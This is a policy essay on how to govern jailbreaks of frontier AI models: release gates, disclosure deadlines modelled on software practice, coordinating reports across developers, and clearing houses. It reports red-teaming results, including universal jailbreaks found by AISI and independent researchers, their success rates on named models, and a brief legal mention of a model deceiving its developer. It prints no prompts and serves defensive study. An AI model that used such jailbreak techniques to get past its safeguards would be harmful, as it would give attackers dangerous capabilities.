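Under a hard gate, a developer couldn't release a model while a tester had a universal jailbreak that worked on it. The developer has already decided that the model is too dangerous to offer without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak may remove most of their benefit. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from its automated search on GPT-5.6 Sol with blocking turned off. The model solved 83.0% of the benchmark's tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so an attacker who could get that jailbreak past the safeguards would have had almost all of the model's capability.

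Developers are more likely to delay a launch than to withdraw a model afterwards. Once customers depend on a model, withdrawing it disrupts their work, as the suspension of Fable 5 did.

The main objection to holding up a release is that no model would pass if testers looked hard enough. Xander Davies of AISI reported in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every leading system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed at five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

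If only jailbreaks that testers had found could block a release, developers would have a reason to look less hard. They could give testers two days instead of two weeks, or choose less skilled testers. Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Whatever its reasons, a strict rule of this kind would have made that decision attractive, while OpenAI's openness to AISI would have delayed GPT-5.6.

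Delaying a release also has a downside for defenders. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this advantage may shrink as models improve. Defenders who get the model early can repair their systems before attackers catch up. This is a good reason to give the model to defenders, but a weaker reason to release it to everyone, since OpenAI already has a programme for verified security staff. However, some small organisations that need the help will never apply to that programme, and a public release would reach them.

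The alternative is to judge each jailbreak by its severity and by how hard it is to find. Davies's results suggest that developers can make jailbreaks harder to find. He found that a model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resists jailbreaks, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. He credits the improvement in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. A developer can therefore make its next model safer by spending money on safeguards, but can't expect it to be safer just because it is more capable.

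Judging a jailbreak by the effort needed to find it can mislead, because only the first attacker has to make that effort. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 60 hours to find, and the finder shares it with 99 other people before the developer blocks it. That averages 36 minutes per person. A team of ten could also put in those 60 hours in less than a day. A long search protects the public only if the developer can detect the jailbreak and block it before it spreads.

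A narrower rule would keep the useful part of each approach by holding up a release only for jailbreaks that are universal, work on long agent tasks and give attackers substantially more than they could get elsewhere. The developer would have to block every known jailbreak of this kind, and an outside tester would have to confirm this on the version planned for release. The tester would then search that version for new ones for a fixed number of hours, with a standard level of access. Every model with dangerous capabilities would get the same search, so a developer couldn't pass by inviting fewer testers.

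The number of hours would depend on how much protection the model needs. Testers would need about 120 hours without success to be 95% confident that a universal jailbreak takes an average of at least 40 hours to find, by the same calculation as for Anthropic's 1,700 hours of testing. Four testers could do that in a week. A model close to Anthropic's Tier 2 should have to meet a much higher standard, perhaps several hundred hours.

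This rule would probably have delayed GPT-5.5 by a few days while OpenAI corrected the configuration and AISI retried its jailbreak, plus about a week for the new search. That seems a short delay for finding out whether the fix worked. OpenAI might have needed several more weeks if AISI had then found another jailbreak in six hours.

GPT-5.6 is a harder case. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks within hours, so the model would have failed even the 40-hour standard, and nobody knows how long OpenAI would have needed to meet it. OpenAI could have limited the model to its trusted partners until then. Whether that would have been worth it depends on how much more an attacker could do with GPT-5.6 than with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale and which AISI had also broken within hours. If the difference was small, holding back GPT-5.6 would have protected very few people.

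## How long may a jailbreak in a released model be kept secret?

Once a model is released, anyone who learns of a working jailbreak can use it the same day. A finder who keeps the jailbreak secret avoids spreading it, but others may still discover it themselves, and customers who don't know about it can't take precautions. Software researchers handle this by giving the vendor a deadline, usually 45 to 120 days. No major AI developer appears to have accepted a deadline for jailbreaks.

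### The deadlines in software

CERT/CC announced a 45-day deadline in October 2000 and still uses it. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a fix. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also believes that if nobody published flaws responsibly, many finders would publish on their own to force vendors to act. According to Government Technology, the security specialist Alan Paller objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he admitted that CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

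Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many of those fixes took over six months and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension, which the team grants if a fix is nearly ready. About one fix in eight came during the extension, so some vendors probably time their fixes to the team's deadline.

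Project Zero has changed its rules several times. IT Pro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a trial in which the team waited the full 90 days before publishing a flaw's details, even if the vendor fixed it early, to encourage thorough fixes and give users time to install them. Since 2021, Project Zero has published the details 30 days after a fix, provided the vendor met the deadline.

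Willis (2025) announced another trial in July 2025. Project Zero now names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. It also gives the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds all technical details. The early notice lets the many companies that build other firms' components into their own products know to expect a fix. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a public list of these notices, still had new entries in November 2026.

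HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, gives vendors 60 days before it publishes a flaw, and sometimes 30 more, for instance when a vendor has stayed in touch and is about to release a fix. If a vendor doesn't reply within 15 days, HiddenLayer publishes after 45 days. It asks people who find flaws in its own products to give it at least 90 days' notice, which is more than it normally gives others. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the longest deadline of the four, 120 days, but allows no extensions.

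| Organisation | Usual deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter, with no set number | Longer if the repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Up to 14 days |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days | Shorter, with no set number | 30 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

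### What AI developers have promised

In June, Anthropic promised to start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This is still the most specific public promise.

Anthropic's promise of immediate mitigation covers very few cases. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic also decides when it has confirmed the severity, and sets no limit on how long that may take. For other jailbreaks, it proposes to match its response to the severity score, but does not specify a number of days for any level.

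OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear to publish a deadline either. FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to its findings, then dispute the severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee any action.

Some of these companies are firmer when they report flaws in other people's software. Anthropic gives other vendors 90 days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable, and OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. But it reserves the right to publish without consent if the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently. Participants in OpenAI's own bounty programs have no equivalent right to publish without OpenAI's consent.

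If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Google's Project Zero team treats it as an ordinary bug and publishes the technical details. Google declines to handle jailbreaks as security flaws, so by Project Zero's reasoning anyone could publish a Gemini jailbreak immediately. Publishing would be reckless if the jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but a developer that won't accept jailbreak reports has little right to demand that the people who find jailbreaks keep them secret.

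### What a longer wait costs

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a constant 10% chance in any 30 days that an attacker finds the same technique. The chance that an attacker has found it after *t* days is then 1 − 0.9^(*t*/30).

| Time without a fix | Chance that an attacker has found the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% |
| 45 days | 15% |
| 90 days | 27% |
| One year | 72% |

If a developer takes 90 days instead of 14 to fix a jailbreak, an attacker is therefore more than five times as likely to discover it before the fix. This is a reason to fix jailbreaks quickly, but it doesn't justify the finder publishing the prompt after 14 days, because that would give an unfixed jailbreak to every attacker.

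A deadline reduces the risk only if it makes the developer work faster. Suppose a developer would take 90 days without a deadline, but the finder gives it 14 days and publishes the full prompt if it misses the deadline. If the developer misses a share *m* of such deadlines, attackers get the technique in about 5% × (1 − *m*) + 100% × *m* of cases. This is lower than the 27% for a 90-day fix only if the developer misses fewer than about 23% of deadlines.

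If the finder threatens to publish only a general description of the jailbreak, a missed deadline does much less damage. This puts less pressure on the company, but questions from customers and officials may be enough to make it hurry.

Project Zero can threaten full publication because its reports are hard to turn into attacks. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws, and the team typically publishes only one of them. It argues that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have succeeded without its help. A finished jailbreak prompt usually needs only to be copied, so applying the same rule to prompts is much more dangerous.

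### How often two people find the same flaw

The figure of 10% a month is much higher than estimates for software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined a private collection of zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance of outsiders discovering a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within the first 90 days. On average, the flaws survived for 6.9 years.

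Individual flaws varied widely around that average. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Vendors were no quicker to fix severe flaws than minor ones.

Herr, Schneier and Morris made a higher estimate the same year. Using public records of flaws in products such as web browsers and Android, they concluded that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. At a constant rate, that is about 4% to 5% over 90 days, still far below the 27% in the illustration.

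The two studies measured different things. RAND compared a private collection with public information, which would miss any flaw that two groups had both found and kept secret. Ablon (2017) warned that the results apply only to similar collections. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at popular products that many people search for flaws, where duplicates should be more common. At the conference session *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) also noted that the period chosen can greatly change the rate of duplicates.

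Some people in the zero-day trade doubted RAND's figures. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown of Exodus, which had supplied a zero-day to a law enforcement customer, as saying the average shelf life was closer to one year.

Jailbreaks are probably easier to rediscover, at least on weakly protected models. Finding one often takes little effort, as FAR.AI's tests on Grok showed. Attackers are also looking for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

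Many people start from the same published techniques, so they are likely to combine them in similar ways. Barton-Cooper says that a jailbreak he found in September 2025 closely resembled one that Pliny the Liberator later published for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though they had worked independently.

FAR.AI's tests found many jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so keeping one of them secret would have protected very few people, because an attacker could have used another. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. If someone did find one, it would be much more valuable to an attacker, and keeping it secret would do more good. The companies with the best safeguards therefore have the strongest case for an embargo.

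A jailbreak might also be less likely than a software flaw to be useful to a second finder, because developers retrain classifiers and replace models every few months and may block a technique by accident. A developer can also watch for people trying a reported technique on its servers, which the maker of a downloaded program usually can't do. It could use records of these attempts and duplicate reports to its bounty to estimate a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks.

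### Four clocks

A developer can answer an email within a day and block the reported wording soon after, but it may need weeks to retrain a classifier. If the finder sets only one deadline, the developer can meet it even if it leaves the public unprotected until the last day. A separate deadline for each stage would prevent this. The deadlines below are suggestions for a serious jailbreak in a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

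| Clock | What stops it | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A member of staff replies and gives the finder a way to track the report | 2 working days |
| First mitigation | The developer blocks the reported attack or restricts access to the capability | 7 days, or at once if attackers are using it |
| Verified fix | An outside tester tries new variants and the fix holds | 45 days |
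| Publication | The finder publishes a general account | After the verified fix, or after 45 days without one |

All four clocks should start when the finder sends the report. If they started only after the developer confirmed the problem, the developer could gain time by leaving the report unread.

Forty-five days is about twice as long as Anthropic needed to retrain Fable 5's cyber classifier and half of Project Zero's deadline. It doesn't include the further 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a fix, because users of a hosted model have nothing to install.

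Publishing technical details after the fix is also less urgent for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. Attackers study software patches to work out what was wrong, so Project Zero thinks defenders should have the same information promptly. Outsiders can't take apart a classifier that stays on the company's servers, although they can test it with new prompts.

When attackers are already exploiting a software flaw, an early warning lets users disconnect the affected program or look for signs of a break-in. A warning about a jailbreak is less useful because the likely victims often don't use the model and can't change its safeguards. Active misuse should therefore shorten the deadline for the first mitigation more than it shortens the wait before publication.

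### When no complete fix exists

Developers can rarely prove that they have blocked every variant of a jailbreak. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny claimed that no developer had ever fully fixed one of his jailbreaks. If a prompt stopped working, he said, a few retries or small changes in wording would make it work again. The interview includes no independent check of this claim, which concerned models such as GPT-4o that had weaker protection than the best models of 2026. Even so, it is a reason for finders not to assume that a blocked prompt has become harmless.

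Hardware makers sometimes cannot fix a flaw. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a flaw in the first code that the iPhone XS, XR and 11 run when they start. Apple builds this code into the chip, so no update can change it and these phones will always be vulnerable. Letem světem Applem's *Bezpečnostní noční můra pro Apple* (2026) reports that the firm told Apple in advance and coordinated with it before releasing complete working code.

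Paradigm Shift's decision is a poor guide to handling a dangerous AI jailbreak. The iPhone attack works over USB, so an attacker needs physical access to the phone, whereas a person can use a jailbreak prompt from anywhere. Waiting longer would not have made the iPhone flaw fixable, but an AI developer can usually reduce the danger while it works on a fix.

CERT/CC allows more time for difficult repairs, and Project Zero kept Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws, secret for 216 days. An AI developer should also be able to get an extension, but only if it restricts the affected capability in the meantime. The restriction would give the public some protection and the developer a commercial reason to finish the fix.

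If the developer refuses to fix the jailbreak or restrict the capability, the finder should be free to say so publicly, without releasing the prompt. Under a similar rule, when a fix is unlikely to arrive in time, HiddenLayer expects the maintainer to publish advice on reducing the danger, and may then share details to help others protect themselves.

The iPhone case is closer to that of an open-weight model. An embargo gives the developer time to protect its next model, but it does not protect the copies people have already downloaded. The developer and finder should still keep the prompt private, because a published prompt would work on those copies indefinitely.

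### What a finder can safely publish

Announcing that a jailbreak exists is usually safe within a week or so. OpenAI expects every model to have some universal jailbreaks, so an attacker learns little from hearing that someone has reported another. Willis calls such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notice also lets outsiders see how long the report has been open.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, developers may fear that even a bare announcement could cause a panic. A regular public list would reduce that danger, because customers who saw several open reports for every leading model would be less likely to treat each new one as an emergency. The list could also record how long each fix took, one of the statistics Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish.

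Naming the class of technique helps other developers test their own models, but a detailed description can give attackers most of what they need. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists jailbreaks with a severity rating, the models affected and a summary. At least one summary describes the attacker's approach in enough detail for a reader to try to imitate it, though 0DIN rated that jailbreak low severity, so the risk may be acceptable. For a biological jailbreak, a finder should wait for the fix and then publish only a broad category already familiar from the literature.

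Publishing the list of affected models helps customers and puts pressure on the slowest developer, but it also shows attackers which models to target. A finder can reduce this risk by waiting to publish the list until the deadline for the fix has passed. After that, a developer that hasn't fixed the jailbreak shouldn't stay unnamed just because other companies have fixed it.

If a jailbreak prompt gets dangerous help from a model, the full prompt should stay private even after a fix, because people can reword it or use it on older models. The finder can still publish the dates and the general results. Others would have to take those results on trust unless an outside tester had received the prompt and confirmed them.

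### Two finders who held back

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. A year earlier he had publicly announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models instead of reporting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025). He said it had got the models to help with illegal drugs, the nerve agent VX and malware. OpenAI had just started a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in the models. But the models were open-weight, so OpenAI couldn't have repaired the downloaded copies even if he had reported the jailbreak privately.

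The July 2026 claim rests on Pliny's word, because outsiders can't reproduce a jailbreak without the prompt. A month earlier, Anthropic had disputed his account of breaking Fable 5. Withholding the prompt keeps it from people who would have copied it, but does much less good if the developer doesn't receive it either, because the model stays vulnerable to anyone who finds the same technique.

Barton-Cooper has given a fuller account of his own jailbreak. He works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, but published the account in a personal capacity. In September 2025 he was preparing to release research code when he realised he could easily turn one of its prompts into a universal jailbreak. He says he got it working reliably on one model in two or three hours. Within about three days he had confirmed it worked on three of the four leading models he tried.

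He began reporting it that month, using official channels where he could find them and personal contacts elsewhere. His account appeared in 2026, at least ten months after those first reports, longer than any of the usual software deadlines. By then he had tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 forbidden requests. On the nine most vulnerable models, it succeeded between 84% and 100% of the time. It never succeeded on the three most recent Anthropic models he tried.

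An AI model graded the answers, so some of the scores may be wrong. A biologist at SecureBio who reviewed some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok found missing steps and scientific errors, but judged that the models had still given extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects. This makes Barton-Cooper's claim better supported than Pliny's, though no outsider has published a full replication.

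He published the success rates and a broad description of the method, whose parts had all been published before. He withheld the prompt and how he had combined those parts, but offered a fuller description to affected developers and government institutes. He acknowledged that naming the weakest models could help attackers choose a target, but decided it was more important that the public and the developers' own safety teams have the information.

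That decision seems right after such a long wait. At the illustrative rate of 10% a month, the chance that an attacker had found the technique by then would have been about two-thirds, and Pliny had already published something similar.

Barton-Cooper says some developers fixed the jailbreak while others released new models that were still vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its reasoning set low, fully answered 34% of the forbidden requests. Grok 4 had been one of the easiest models to break in autumn 2025, but Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer, which was incomplete. SpaceXAI may have fixed the specific jailbreak he reported or blocked it through general improvements. He couldn't tell which, because the company had sent him only an automated reply.

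## Who besides the developer should be told?

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. If the finder tells only one company, attackers who discover the technique can still use it on the other companies' models. Telling all of them raises the risk of a leak, because more people know about the jailbreak.

A rough calculation suggests that telling every affected company is usually safer than telling only one. Suppose a jailbreak works on seven companies' models, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker discovers it in any 30 days. If the finder tells one company and the other six never learn of it, there is a 72% chance that an attacker will discover it within a year, while six models are still vulnerable. Now suppose the finder tells all seven, each takes 45 days to fix it, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in that time. The chance that an attacker gets it before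 the fixes are ready is then about 26%. Each company's chance of a leak would have to be about 15% for the two risks to be equal.

These numbers are invented, and they apply only if every company acts on the warning. Warning a company that does nothing adds to the risk of a leak without protecting anyone. The finder can reduce this problem by first trying the prompt on each model, then sending it only to companies whose models it breaks and that have named someone to receive it.

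In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, says people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to email a single company, post it on social media before someone else gets the credit, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

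Some of those organisations may not be model developers. Longpre mentions Cursor and Perplexity, which build products on other companies' models. Such a company can't retrain the model, but it can add its own filters or restrict what its product can do.

### What developers already tell one another

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participating companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

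The agreement lets members share information about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, including who is attacking a model and how; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The recipient may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. A company that learned of a jailbreak of a rival's model this way presumably couldn't mention it in a sales pitch.

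The Forum says the agreement enables members to share, which suggests that a member may also choose not to. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

Little is known about how much Frontier Model Forum members use its information exchange. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had shared material including "jailbreak repositories". In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures and no example of one member fixing a jailbreak because another had warned it.

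In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. But they studied reporting forms and policies, so they could easily have missed confidential exchanges.

FAR.AI's tests of July 2026 are some evidence that the agreement hasn't made members' defences equally strong. More than a year after the members signed, hundreds of attacks that failed against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still worked on Google's. The other members' experience in blocking these attacks could have helped Google, but nobody outside the Forum knows whether they offered it. SpaceXAI, whose model did worst, isn't a member. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies.

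Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. It could safely report how many jailbreaks members shared and in how many cases a recipient found its own model vulnerable, since neither number would help an attacker.

Competition law may make companies cautious, since regulators are wary of rivals who exchange confidential information. The Forum says it designed its arrangements to comply. Meserole, who heads the Forum, still asked in his testimony of 4 June 2026 for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 eight days later.

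An independent finder can't count on this channel, because it connects the members with one another. If someone reports a jailbreak to Anthropic, the warning reaches Google through the Forum only if Anthropic passes it on.

### Four designs for a coordinator

Longpre's talk drew on a March 2025 paper with 34 authors. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises the paper's proposals, which include a standard report form for AI flaws, legal wording to protect good-faith researchers, and bounties for flaws. The paper also calls for a central body to coordinate disclosure. Two of its authors, Cohen and Sherrets, describe this body in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* as a hub that would collect and analyse flaws and help organisations share them. Both work for HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes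 for companies and would probably gain business if more developers opened one.

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. It is an open-source website where anyone can write one report and choose several recipients. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous. The forms ranged from seven fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI).

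Short forms often omit information engineers need. Developers said they wanted the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only two, CERT/CC's and Google's, ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although this largely determines how quickly the recipient must act. FLARE-AI requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields, showing only those relevant to the case. It then produces a file that recipients' software can read.

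Someone who finds a jailbreak could also tell CERT/CC, which has long coordinated the response to software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for handling reports. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. CERT/CC can also publish a notice and give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for software flaws, which would help companies confirm that they are discussing the same jailbreak.

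FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July, and it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The finder could download the report and send it to other organisations by hand.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that, besides delivering reports, would check submitters' identities, grade their findings, manage the embargo, and pay rewards from a fund that developers provide. CNAS would give a similar job to two US agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would also meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

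| Proposal | What it would receive | Who would grade | Whom it would notify | What it would publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure centre (2025 paper) | Standard reports of any AI flaw | The companies concerned, helped by the standard form | Everyone able to help fix the flaw | Analysis of the flaws it collects |
| FLARE-AI | Any AI flaw or incident, except child sexual abuse material | Each recipient | The organisations the finder selects | Nothing itself, though CERT/CC may publish a notice |
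| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | Jailbreaks of released models, from vetted submitters | Its own staff with outside specialists | All affected developers and relevant government bodies at once | How often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's fixes take |
| CNAS's standing process | Newly reported jailbreaks | CAISI and the NSA | Other US agencies | Whatever the two agencies authorise |

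CNAS would have the agencies test each jailbreak on models from across the industry, but its list of tasks doesn't include warning the developers whose models fail. That may be an oversight, since the agencies would have little reason to run the tests and then withhold the results. Warning those developers should still be an explicit duty, with a deadline, because they can't protect their users from a jailbreak they don't know about.

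FLARE-AI lets the finder choose the recipients and suggests some based on the models named in the report. The suggestions help only if the finder knows which models are affected, and someone who has tested a jailbreak on one chatbot may not know that it works on four others. A coordinator that tried the prompt on every major model would learn which ones are affected.

Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create a new institution, because building on established relationships is faster. That is sensible advice for a crisis next month. But the Forum runs one of those channels, and its members would face more outside scrutiny if a clearing house published how long each of them took to fix a jailbreak.

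### The objections

A clearing house would hold working attacks on many companies' models, so it would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk. FLARE-AI avoids it by not storing reports centrally, and finders can create and download a report without sending it anywhere. But every recipient still gets a copy, so the risk moves to CERT/CC and the developers.

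A clearing house that grades jailbreaks can't work this way, because it needs the prompts to run its tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training classifiers. Developers already keep such collections, which thieves could also target, but the clearing house's would be particularly attractive because it would hold unfixed jailbreaks for every company. The clearing house could limit the damage from a theft by deleting each full prompt once the jailbreak is fixed and leaving copies with the affected developers, who need them for retesting.

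Sorting reports could also be slow. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the numbering system for software flaws, held a forum in July on flaws discovered with AI. Participants described growing workloads at every stage, from checking reports to repairing the software. A jailbreak clearing house would also have to find biologists and chemists to judge the model's answers.

It could avoid most of the delay by warning developers before it grades anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list grading ahead of notification, and if grading took three weeks, developers might lose three weeks of work on a fix. Staff could rerun the prompt on each company's model and alert the affected companies the same day. Rerunning a prompt takes much less expertise than scoring severity. Automated graders could help, but a person would have to check what they rejected, since FAR.AI's missed nearly a quarter of real jailbreaks.

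Companies may fear that a government told of every jailbreak will use some of them to block releases. CNAS's proposal raises this concern most directly, since its possible responses range from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to users with verified identities to cutting off the public. The NSA had already advised the White House before the action against Fable 5. An intelligence agency may also want to leave a jailbreak in a foreign company's model unfixed so that the agency can exploit it.

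CNAS replies that a standing process would give officials reliable evidence without making the decision for them. The Fable 5 affair supports this, because Amazon's finding reached the White House without any such process and the government acted before CAISI had tested the safeguards. But this is an argument for technical testing by the government, and it doesn't require the same agencies to control when a finder may publish. An independent coordinator could send CAISI the jailbreak on the day it warned the developers while keeping control over publication.

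CERT/CC is the most practical candidate because it already has the staff, the contacts and a publication deadline. It has ties to the US government, since CISA uses CERT/CC's VINCE platform as its main tool for disclosing flaws, and a British or Chinese developer might hesitate to rely on it. But it has far more experience than anyone else of persuading rival companies to keep a shared flaw secret for a few weeks.

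Liability is harder to deal with, because a company may fear that acknowledging a report will help a future plaintiff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to SB 3444, a bill that would have limited AI companies' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 and retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed it from the start.

A clearing house would partly remove the advantage of staying silent. It would have a dated copy of the report and proof that the company had received it, so a company that did nothing would look worse in court than one that had replied and fixed the problem. Some companies might refuse to take part. Lawmakers could encourage them to join by preventing plaintiffs from using the sharing of a jailbreak, by itself, as evidence of negligence, while leaving companies liable for failing to fix it.

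### The US clearing house for software flaws

The US government already has an AI clearing house, but it is for software flaws. Section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. It was to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, on a voluntary basis, to find and confirm flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. The section doesn't mention jailbreaks.

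The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in flaws and rank them by priority. After the launch, the law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that the system wasn't open to the public and that it was still unclear how it worked.

By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, had explained that Gold Eagle removes duplicate reports, checks the rest and discloses flaws through VINCE. Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programmes, and CISA tells people who find ordinary software flaws to keep reporting them through VINCE.

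Gold Eagle therefore handles the flaws an AI model finds, not weaknesses in the model's own safeguards. If Fable 5 had found an unknown flaw in the open-source code that Amazon's researchers gave it, Gold Eagle could have helped get the flaw fixed. The technique that got Fable 5 to look for the flaw would have been outside Gold Eagle's stated purpose.

The agencies could perhaps agree with companies to accept jailbreak reports too. VINCE would be a natural place to handle them, since FLARE-AI's reports can already go there. Trust would be the main obstacle. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the present system already depends on companies trusting it enough to share what they find. They would probably trust it less with jailbreaks, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helps run Gold Eagle, was also closely involved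 in the decision to restrict Fable 5.

Legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats. Wiley Rein advised clients in September to check whether the law fully covered Gold Eagle, and warned that it would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Congress wrote the law for threats to computer networks, so a company sharing a biological jailbreak would have even less reason to rely on it.

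### When the law requires a report

All these channels are voluntary. The Forum distinguishes them from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority after a defined event. The EU and California require AI developers to report certain incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for these reports for companies that sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but the Act's general duty still applies to it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

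| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| 24 hours | – | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (report to a suitable authority, such as the police) |
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | – |
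| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | – |
| 10 days | A death | – |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Any other critical safety incident |

The European deadlines apply to a first report and start when the developer learns that its model was involved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. These rules partly address the Forum's complaint that short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand the cause. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident.

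### Does a jailbreak without known harm count?

On a plain reading, a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm is not a reportable incident under either the European or the Californian rules. The European duty applies only when the model has contributed to one of the listed harms. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident also require harm: death or injury from a stolen or altered model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from a loss of control. The fourth requires no injury, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, which is different from a user tricking a model into answering.

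Anthropic would therefore not have had to report Amazon's finding to the AI Office or to California as an incident. The same applies to OpenAI and the universal jailbreak AISI found in GPT-5.5.

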